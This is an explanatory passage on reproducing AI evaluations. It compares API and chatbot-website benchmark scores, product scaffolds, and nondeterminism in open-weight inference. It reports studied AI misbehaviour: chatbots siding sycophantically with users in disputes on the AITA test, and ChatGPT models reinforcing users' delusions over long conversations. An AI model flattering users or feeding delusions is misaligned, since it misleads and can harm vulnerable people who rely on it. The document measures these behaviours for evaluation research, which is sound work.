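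Operator's successors have changed just as fast. OpenAI now labels its launch post for ChatGPT agent, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, notes that the available models vary as OpenAI retires older ones. OpenAI released the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025 and later scheduled its closure for August 9, 2026, as MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports. Its replacement is a desktop app that contains another agent, ChatGPT Work, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. These products have different models and tools, so Operator's scores don't carry over to them.

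Good recordings still let others verify results. Xue and colleagues used Operator's saved runs to test a new version of WebJudge that they had trained only on other agents. A sceptical reader could watch the Emergence videos of the Booking.com failures and decide whether the reviewers were too strict. But no recording can show how Operator would have done if it had had to finish within 25 steps, a question that Xue and colleagues' step limits raise. A viewer can cut the recording at step 25, but Operator might have worked differently had it known about the limit.

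The websites change too, which affects open agents equally. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web benchmark of 2023, 47% had become impossible or had an outdated reference solution. They promise to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable but means that scores from different years come from different tests. Because pages change, GAIA's questions often specify a date or a version of a page. Gou and colleagues save a copy of every page an answer cites, so that a price that was correct in May isn't marked wrong in June, but an agent that runs later still browses a web that has changed. Some evaluators avoid the problem by having agents search a fixed collection of documents, which rules out tasks like checking whether a hotel has a room free next week.

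## Do tests run through an API describe the product people use?

With an API, evaluators avoid nearly all the manual work that Operator required, and most published benchmark scores come from APIs. But most people use the website or app. Whether an API score also describes the product depends on what the company's software does between the user and the model.

### What a product adds to its model

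When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's software first selects a model to answer it. The software puts a hidden system prompt before the question, along with the earlier conversation and any stored facts about the user. It also sets the reasoning effort and sampling settings and gives the model tools such as web search. A filter may then block or replace the answer. A developer who sends the same question through the API gets much less of this by default and adds what they want.

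Some of these layers have visible effects. The Decoder reports that researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about the news in German-speaking countries. Two sites owned by Axel Springer, a publisher that has a licensing deal with OpenAI, made up about 13% of the references in answers from the website and 2% in answers from the API.

Routing between models is harder to observe. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might move a sensitive conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that there is no indication that API requests for GPT-4o are rerouted in the same way.

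### The Stanford audit

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and their APIs between March 6 and May 24, 2026. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, asking every question five times through the website and five times through the API.

The researchers had to partly guess which API model matched which website model, because companies rarely reveal the exact version, or checkpoint, their websites use. They relied on documentation, release announcements and the model names on the websites.

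| Website model | Closest API model | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Test-retest agreement, API | Test-retest agreement, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
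| Claude Opus 4.6 | claude-opus-4-6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | gemini-3-flash-preview, low thinking | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | gemini-3-flash-preview, high thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Six of the benchmarks are older tests of general ability: ARC (school science), GSM8K (maths word problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (choosing the right word for a blank). Together they have 28,659 questions, too many to put through a website, so the team used a published selection of the 858 most informative.

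The other three cover behaviour that a product's extra layers might change. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of expert facts. AITA, named after a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, tests sycophancy. The model receives a dispute described by the person in the right and, separately, a reversed version in which the person asking is in the wrong. It fails if it sides with the person asking both times.

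The team tried to rule out five other explanations for any difference between the website and API answers. To limit differences in routing, they sent every request from one network and kept all of a company's accounts on the same subscription plan. They turned off memory and chat history and gave each trial a new browser profile, so that personalization could not affect the answers. They also turned off tools, but Gemini's web search can't be turned off, so every Gemini prompt began with a request not to search. Because companies update their models, software held each question until all the website and API sessions were ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. The team reduced the websites' answers to plain text and scored both sets of answers with the same program. A person checked 1,280 of the program's readings and agreed with 98.7% of them.

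One check on routing was less reassuring for ChatGPT than for Claude and Gemini. Accuracy on BBQ barely varied between accounts for those two, but one of three ChatGPT accounts scored 90.7% while the other two scored 93.8% and 93.9%. Chance could explain the difference, though it is about as large as the average gap between API and website. The paper's main text also describes a new chat for every question, while an appendix describes asking the BBQ questions one after another in a single session. This discrepancy probably doesn't matter, at least for BBQ, because a rerun with new chats changed the accuracy of the two systems tried by less than a percentage point.

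To estimate the average gap, the team fitted a mixed-effects model:

$$
y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \gamma_{0j} + \gamma_{1j}x + u_k + v_\ell + \varepsilon
$$

Here $y$ is 1 if system $k$ answered question $\ell$ of benchmark $j$ correctly on a given run and 0 if it didn't, and $x$ is 1 for the API and 0 for the website. The terms $u_k$, $v_\ell$ and $\gamma_{0j}$ allow for stronger systems, easier questions and easier benchmarks, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The average gap in accuracy between the API and the website is $\beta_1$, and $\gamma_{1j}$ lets that gap differ between benchmarks.

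### How large the gap was

The API's average lead was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Resampling questions within the nine benchmarks gave a lead of 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The wider interval is the better guide to the lead on a tenth benchmark because it reflects how much the lead varied across the nine.

The API's lead over the website varied widely by benchmark. It was 11.9 points on AITA and 5.3 on WinoGrande, but on ARC (0.3) and HellaSwag (0.9) it was too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out AITA would lower the unweighted average of the nine gaps from about 3.5 points to 2.4. The largest single difference was also on AITA, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person asking in both versions of a dispute 27% of the time through the API and 56% of the time on the website. GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 94.0% of the WinoGrande questions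 correctly through the API and 75.0% on the website.

All seven systems did better on average through the API, but not on every benchmark. GPT 5.3 Instant was more accurate on the website than through the API by 2.5 points on BBQ and about 3 points on HellaSwag.

Wang and colleagues also misleadingly describe the move from API to website as comparable to downgrading a full model version. Across nine benchmarks, GPT 5.4 Thinking's API and website scores differed by an average of 5.0 points, ignoring the direction of the difference. On the same measure, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off differed by 4.5 points through the API. But the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would usually have raised the score. The comparison does show that the gap between API and website is big enough to matter to someone choosing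 between two similar models.

The rankings of the seven systems also changed. The average rank correlation between API and website was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.07 on GSM8K. All seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% on GSM8K through the API, so a few questions could reorder them. Comparing one set of API runs with another would show how much of the reordering is noise. Some reversals are harder to attribute to noise, such as the one on WinoGrande, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 on the website.

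### How consistent the answers were

Test-retest agreement measures whether a system does equally well on the same question each time. For one question, it is the share of pairs of runs with the same outcome, right or wrong. Five runs make ten pairs. If a system answers correctly four times and wrongly once, the four correct runs make six matching pairs, and the wrong run matches none of them:

$$
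\frac{\binom{4}{2}+\binom{1}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}}=\frac{6+0}{10}=0.6.
$$

Three right answers and two wrong ones give an agreement of $(3+1)/10=0.4$, the lowest possible value for five runs. A question that the system always gets wrong scores a perfect 1, even if the wrong answers differ.

Averaged over all questions and systems, agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites, a difference of 2.1 points. The difference looks small because most questions are easy enough for a system to answer correctly every time. If every unstable question had exactly one run out of five that differed from the others, these averages would mean that about 8% of questions were unstable through the API and 13% on the websites. ChatGPT accounts for much of the difference, and the worst case was again GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, with 95.9% agreement through the API and 77.5% on the website.

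### Could API settings reproduce the website?

If evaluators could copy a product's settings into their API requests, they could easily simulate the product. The Stanford team tried three ways of doing this.

First, they added system prompts. Public copies exist for five of the seven systems, though they may be incomplete or out of date. With the prompts, test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. The paper puts the average gap, ignoring direction, at 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them, while averaging the 45 individual gaps in its appendix gives 3.8 and 4.2.

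The averages hide some large effects, particularly on AITA. The system prompt lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's score from 84.8% to 73.4%, near the website's 75.6%. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the website's 66.8%, and raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the website's 68.1%. An approximate copy of a system prompt can therefore make the API a worse stand-in for the website than no prompt at all.

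Second, the team varied temperature and top_p on four models, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight tests. The newest Claude and GPT models would no longer fully allow this experiment. Third, the team varied the amount of reasoning, which made a significant difference in one of eight tests, by 2.2 points.

These last two experiments covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were fairly small, so settings could still explain the large gaps on AITA and WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning turned off, so even if the website skips reasoning on questions that look short and easy, that would not by itself bring the score down to 75%.

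The website and the API may have been running different checkpoints, and nobody outside the companies can test whether they were. Wang and colleagues call this their central limitation. If the checkpoints did differ, some of the gap comes from the model itself, and no setting could close that part. The benchmark questions are also unlike ordinary messages (each ARC prompt, for example, begins with 25 worked questions), and the team tested one subscription plan per company.

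Whether the website is more or less accurate than the API may depend on the user's plan. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT 5.3 Instant on ChatGPT's website without logging in, while the Stanford team used Enterprise accounts. Both teams compared the website with the same API model. On BBQ, the logged-out website was less accurate than the API, and the Enterprise website was more accurate. The difference could also be noise, because the teams used different samples of questions and the logged-out gap was statistically significant only on SafetyBench, the other benchmark in the logged-out study.

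In the logged-out study, web search had a larger effect than the choice between website and API. Turning search on reduced accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the website or the API did better. The Stanford figures come from systems with search switched off or discouraged, so they don't describe ChatGPT as many people use it.

### Long conversations

Single questions can't show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation goes on. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5) and route (website or API). Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, seemed to be entering a manic episode, or wanted to explore a half-formed idea. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand.

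Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, which can exceed 3 because one reply can contain several instances.

| | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
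| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o showed more harmful behaviour through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed less. From the older model to the newer one, harmful behaviour fell by about 85% through the API but by about 69% on the website, so someone who tested only through the API would have overestimated OpenAI's progress.

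Only the ChatGPT-4o gap is clearly too large to be due to chance. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour is 0.31, less than the standard error of either figure (0.65 and 0.42). The ChatGPT-4o gap shrank as the conversations went on. The API version was at first much more likely to reinforce delusions, but after about 15 turns the two versions behaved alike, so a shorter test would have shown a bigger difference.

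Part of the ChatGPT gap could also come from OpenRouter, the service the team used to reach the API, which passes requests on to many companies' models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) had models rate claims from 0 to 100 and stopped using OpenRouter after finding that ratings obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs. However, a 10-point difference on that scale would not obviously produce a gap as large as ChatGPT-4o's.

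### Moderation

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether websites are more cautious than APIs. In one week of October 2025, the researchers put 100 sensitive questions and statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and violence, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through each model's website and API. They entered the website prompts by hand because the sites blocked their automation. Several judges compared the website and API answers to each prompt and decided which was more moderated, for example because it refused or left things out.

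| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |
| Two people, judging together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

In the remaining pairs, the judge rated the answers equally moderated or found no moderation in either. The GPT-4o figures are shares of pairs, although the paper's abstract presents them as the rates at which each route moderates its answers. An 18% share means that the website's answer was more heavily moderated in 18 of every 100 pairs, and both answers may have been heavily moderated in many of the others.

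The judges agree that the websites were stricter more often, but their estimates of how much differ widely. Eighteen cases against thirteen could easily be chance, and the human totals come from only ten statements for Gemini and four for ChatGPT. Claude Haiku found a much larger difference, but it agreed with the human judges on ChatGPT's moderation in only 14% of cases. The team also used a trained classifier, which labelled each answer separately. It marked 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers, but for Gemini it marked 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers. The evidence for a stricter website is therefore better for ChatGPT than for Gemini. Some of the difference may also come from the setup, because the team put its opening instruction in the system prompt for API requests but in the user's message on the websites.

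### Changes under the same name

A comparison between an API and a website can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues based their study on an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, whose creator had tested the API model gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025. On the 14 opening messages that the two studies share, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in that test. In early October, the model with the same name showed roughly the reverse. GPT-5 graded both sets. Research assistants also graded the October set and found only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour, so the choice of grader changed the size of the reversal but not its direction.

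OpenAI does say in its documentation that gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using at the time. Even so, two papers could correctly report opposite behaviour for the same model name if their tests ran on different versions.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed on its website but not through its API. Scarso and colleagues asked it to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument that mainstream biologists reject. In late October 2025, the website's ratings ranged from 10 to 92. Within two weeks they had settled around 71, with no announcement, while the API's average remained 24.8. The cause may have been an update to Grok's system prompts, which Musk had shared a post about. The website may also have switched to a different model, because a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, gave the argument 70 through the API later that month.

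By February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings of the argument averaged 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the website. The website average is a poor summary, since thirteen of the fifteen answers were a bare 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. This pattern looks more like a malfunction than a low assessment of the argument. Other models differed less, and in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro rated the argument 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on its website.

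### From chatbots to agents

All of these studies tested chatbots, and the difference between the API and the product could be larger or smaller for agents. An agent takes many steps, so a small difference per step could add up. Over 20 steps that must all succeed, a 99% success rate per step gives 82% overall, while a 98% rate gives 67%. But agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which a chatbot answering a multiple-choice question has no chance to do.

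The most direct evidence about an agent product comes from Claude Code, whose users complained for about six weeks in spring 2026 that its work had become worse. Anthropic found three causes, all in the software around the model. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the program appear frozen, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn instead, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On April 16, it added a system-prompt instruction to be less wordy, then removed it four days later because it had harmed the quality of the code.

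InfoQ reports that these changes did not affect the API or the model's weights. A team that benchmarked Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in early March and again in mid-April would probably have found nothing wrong, even though people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results. Testing Claude Code itself might also have missed the problems, which affected different users at different times. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce them.

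Evaluators can't assume that a product's scaffold will make a model perform better or worse than their own scaffold would. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two coding products with the scaffolds that METR, a research organisation, normally uses in its tests. It compares them on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete about half the time. Claude Code running Opus 4.5 did no better than METR's scaffolds, and neither did Codex running GPT-5. But on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code clearly beat the SEAL scaffold when both used Opus 4.5. The two tests use different tasks, and METR's scaffolds may also suit the model better than SEAL does.

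For agents hosted on a website, even a matched comparison can be impossible, as it was once Operator's website and API ran different models.

### Choosing what to test

The API is the better choice for questions about the model itself, such as whether one model writes better code than another in the same scaffold. It also suits a company that plans to build its own software on the API, because its customers won't encounter the website's system prompt or filters. It is usually the only practical choice for large tests. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the websites. At that rate, the 7,290 website questions for one system would take about six days on a single account. A site's terms of service may also forbid automation.

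Evaluators need to test the product itself to describe what users experience, such as whether a chatbot encourages delusions, which news sites it cites, or whether an agent asks before it spends money. Even a carefully controlled website test may miss something important. The Stanford team, for example, turned memory off, though many users leave it on. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, instead had 15 people give psychological questionnaires to chatbots they had already used for more than six months. This method is closer to everyday use, but it can't separate the effect of memory from everything else the product adds.

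When a company offers both a dated API model and a "latest" one, the evaluator also has to choose which to test. Tests of the dated model are easier to repeat, but the "latest" one is probably closer to the product.

One compromise is to run the whole test through the API and a sample of it on the website during the same days, which gives an estimate of the gap for that test. The sample has to be fairly large. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to detect a small difference, which is about seven points at around 90% accuracy. By the same formula, detecting the 3.4-point average gap from the Stanford audit would take about 700 questions.

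## Does having the weights make a result reproducible?

An evaluator who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can test the same model again in five years. They may still get a different score, because the rest of the agent may have changed and because identical weights can produce different text from the same prompt.

### What else has to stay the same

A language model receives its input as a single string of tokens. The chat template is the code that builds that string from the system prompt, the messages and the tool definitions. It usually comes as a file alongside the weights, and the model's developers can change it without changing the weights.

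This happened with Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's open-weight model for agents. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article from vLLM about its widely used open-source program for running models, advises users to choose a copy of Kimi K2 with a template from after a particular update, because tool calls work better with it. If one evaluator downloaded the model before that update and another downloaded it afterward, they could have had the same weights but different agents.

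| What to fix | What can vary otherwise | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | How messages and tools appear to the model, and whether it reasons first | Save the file with the weights |
| Sampling settings | How random the text is, and how strongly the software discourages repetition | Set every one explicitly |
| Random seed | Which token the sampler draws | Set one for each request |
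| Inference software | The order of the arithmetic, and how the program reads tool calls | Save the whole software image |
| Numerical precision | Rounding | Name the exact weight file |
| Hardware | Rounding, through the choice of GPU code | Record the type and number of GPUs |
| Scaffold | Context, retries and stopping rules | Record the exact state of its code |
| Tools | What the agent reads back | Save versions and replies |
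| Environment | The files, pages or database at the start | Save a copy and restore it before each run |

The safest way to pin a file is by its digest, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the digest, so anyone can use it, unlike a name or version number, to check that they have the same file.

### A six-part chain

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put an open-weight agent in charge of a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, the agent chose target purities for the two products, and ordinary control software tried to reach them. Rosenthal lists six things that make the agent reproducible, and argues that closed APIs weaken at least three of them at once.

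| Part of the chain | Closed API | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor can change or retire them | Fixed, with a saved copy |
| Chat template | Usually hidden | Public |
| Sampling settings | No longer adjustable on many new models | Adjustable |
| Random seeds | Little or no control | Adjustable, but the text may still vary |
| Request protocol | Documented | Documented |
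| Host | The vendor decides how to run the model | The evaluator decides |

Rosenthal's reasons are that vendors retire named versions, update models silently and hide their templates. These reasons cover only two parts of the chain, the weights and the templates, because retirement and silent updates both affect the weights. The claim is still right, because at least four parts are weakened. Vendors have also removed the temperature setting from many newer models, and outsiders can't inspect or replace the vendor's serving software. The request protocol is no worse for closed models, since Rosenthal's open-weight agent used a format that OpenAI designed for its own API.

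One weakness in Rosenthal's setup was that a hosting company, Novita, ran the main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Rosenthal asked for reasoning to be turned off, but Novita's chat template ignored that setting, so the model still reasoned. Rosenthal noticed only because the reasoning appeared in the responses. Fixing the seeds also didn't make runs identical.

The study also shows which results recur in a rerun. A safety check simulated each of the agent's proposals 30 minutes ahead and blocked any that would break a limit. In the first runs at two difficult operating points, it made 48 blocks, seven of which stopped the agent from returning to the correct target. When Rosenthal repeated the runs with new seeds, the check made 47 blocks, none of which stopped the agent from returning to the correct target. The main result, lower control error with the safety check, did recur. The median error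 at the two points was about 0.50 and 0.47 the first time and 0.49 and 0.51 the second, compared with 6.40 and 2.41 without the check.

The chain doesn't list numerical precision separately, though Rosenthal discusses it in an appendix. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super, the second model in the study, in a 4-bit format from the start, and the 16-bit version is a conversion. Evaluators often assume the reverse, that a 16-bit copy of a model is the original and a 4-bit copy is a degraded version.

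### Ten runs of the same society

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They simulated a society of fifty agents, each with a fixed personality description and a memory it wrote itself. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The team ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total.

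Before the first run, they pinned the model's weights (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) and the serving software's image by digest. They ran the model on their own 32 GPUs and checked that the program distributing the requests added no sampling settings. They didn't fix random seeds, so the runs differed only through random sampling and its effects on the timing of the agents' turns.

The team gives three reasons for not using commercial APIs for the repeated runs. Vendors may update a model under the same name during an experiment that takes days, so a difference between two runs might come from the update rather than from chance. Closed models also don't return their full reasoning, which the team needed for its analysis of emotions. Finally, nobody outside the vendor can check which sampling settings it applies.

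A dated API snapshot partly addresses the first objection, if the evaluator trusts the vendor. The third objection applies equally to open weights on a rented host. The team ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through its API only once, to compare models, and does not claim that the result would repeat.

Of 37 measurements of the society, such as how densely the agents were connected, 32 were stable across the ten runs. The standard for "stable" was fairly loose, since the standard deviation between runs could be as much as 71% of the mean. Most varied much less, with a median of 17%. The five unstable measurements had means close to zero, so almost any variation looks large relative to the mean.

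Individual friendships repeated much less. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of agents, 544 became lasting partners in at least one run, but only 23 did so in four or more. That is still more than the roughly 12 expected by chance, given how sociable each agent was. After a single run, a researcher could have reported the society's general structure with some confidence, but not which agents would become friends.

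The model is public, but outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment because the team hasn't released the proprietary platform that ran the society.

### Why identical weights can give different text

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so chance should play no part. The text can still vary because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and this makes the order of additions matter:

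$$
(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.
$$

In the left-hand sum, 0.1 is rounded away because it is so small relative to $10^{20}$. In the right-hand sum, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a GPU gave exactly the same result each time it ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times. This conflicts with a common explanation at the time for why LLM outputs vary between runs, which was that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and therefore add numbers in an unpredictable order.

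The main cause is the batch size. A server saves time by processing several requests together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides up the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. If a request is alone, the GPU may split its numbers between two processors and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, the GPU can keep its processors busy without splitting any request, so it computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two sums can differ in their last digits, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

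Such a small difference usually has no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

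Running the model privately doesn't by itself make a result reproducible, because an evaluator who tests many tasks in parallel still creates batches of varying size with their own requests.

### What deterministic inference costs

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

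The fixed order is slower because it prevents the GPU from dividing the work in the most efficient way. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. SGLang, another open-source program for running models, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for that mode.

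The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed deterministic output, but all eleven had to use the slower kernels. The server's throughput fell by 56%. A slowdown like this makes offering determinism to a few evaluators unattractive for a commercial host.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster method than batch-invariant kernels. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. Their system therefore adds dummy requests to keep the batch size constant during generation. Producing one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with their method. Their guarantee covers only a fixed setup, so a different type of GPU, a new kernel version or another number format can still change the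 text.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Both are common with agents, whose history grows at every step. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang produced exactly the same logits, the scores from which a model chooses its next token, when these conditions varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every kind of test. When the server split the prompt differently, vLLM's deterministic mode produced matching logits in none of 90 comparisons.

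This is a stricter test than most evaluators need, because slightly different logits usually lead to the same token. Still, on some models these "deterministic modes" are not fully deterministic. The inference engine that Qin and colleagues built passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but slower than SGLang's and slower than either program's ordinary mode.

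### How small differences grow over a long task

Suppose that two runs of an agent which have been identical so far have a 0.1% chance of choosing different actions at the next step. The chance that they separate at some point within 100 steps is

$$
1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.095,
$$

or about 9.5%. Over 1,000 steps, it is 63%.

The effect on a benchmark score is much smaller. In a test of 500 such tasks, about 48 would go differently in a second run. If one in five of those changed between success and failure, nine or ten tasks would have a different outcome. Some would change in each direction, so the score would typically move by about three tasks, or 0.6 percentage points. The one-in-five figure is only an assumption, but the example shows why an overall score can repeat well when individual traces don't. This variation matters more to an auditor looking for a rare dangerous action than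 to someone comparing average success rates.

How likely repeated runs are to diverge also depends on how clearly the instructions determine the next action. In Rosenthal's study, the original prompt didn't make clear whether the agent should keep to the specified purities or follow the plant as it drifted. At one operating point, six of ten runs drifted. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, all ten runs at each of the three operating points tested followed numerically identical paths, even though the sampling temperature was 1.0. The agent could word its reasoning differently each time and still choose the same two numbers.

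Deterministic inference is useful for finding bugs, because an evaluator can replay a failure exactly, but it is less useful for measuring reliability. A deterministic agent that succeeds once will succeed every time on that exact prompt and setup, but it might fail if someone changed a comma, so evaluators still need varied runs to learn how often it succeeds.

### When another company hosts the weights

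An evaluator who rents access to an open-weight model lets the host choose the chat template, precision and batch size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts offering the same model also differ in other ways, for example in speed and maximum context length. An agent with a long history might therefore finish a task on one host but exceed the context limit on another.

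Accuracy can also vary between hosts running the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared such hosts on the same tasks. Several scored about the same on easy tasks, but accuracy sometimes differed by tens of percentage points on harder ones. Prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 and response times by a factor of up to 68. More expensive hosts were faster, but price didn't predict accuracy.

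Moonshot AI began testing other companies' versions of its Kimi models after users reported strange benchmark scores. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these scores, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

The company's first test concentrated on tool calls, which matter most for agents. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the host's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own API, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. The measure of agreement is the F1 score. If the official API calls a tool on $n_1$ prompts, the host on $n_2$, and both on $b$ of the same prompts, then

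$$
F_1=\frac{2b}{n_1+n_2}.
$$

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025 the Kimi K2 Thinking model called a tool 1,958 times through Moonshot's standard API and 1,703 times through the hosting company Fireworks. Even if Moonshot's API also called a tool on every prompt where Fireworks did, the F1 score could be at most 93%. Some disagreement is normal because the test ran at temperature 1.0. Moonshot's own faster version of the model made 1,984 calls, 26 more than the standard one. Fireworks's shortfall of 255 is harder to attribute to chance, though it doesn't by itself show that an agent running on Fireworks would complete fewer tasks.

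Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when other companies hosting the model look worse. It has published most of its tests, so those hosts can check the results. The newer version of the test suite has six tests. One uses long mathematics problems and is meant to reveal memory faults and over-compressed weights that short questions miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The coding test, which is the closest to real agent work, isn't public.

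Renting can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Rosenthal first tried to do 1,600 runs of a Nemotron model on NVIDIA's free service. Only 500 finished, and limits on the number of requests caused 700 of the 1,100 failures.

### Detecting a different or compressed model

A host could also save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting this as a standard statistical problem. The evaluator collects answers from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test statistic compares the similarity of answers within each set to their similarity between sets.

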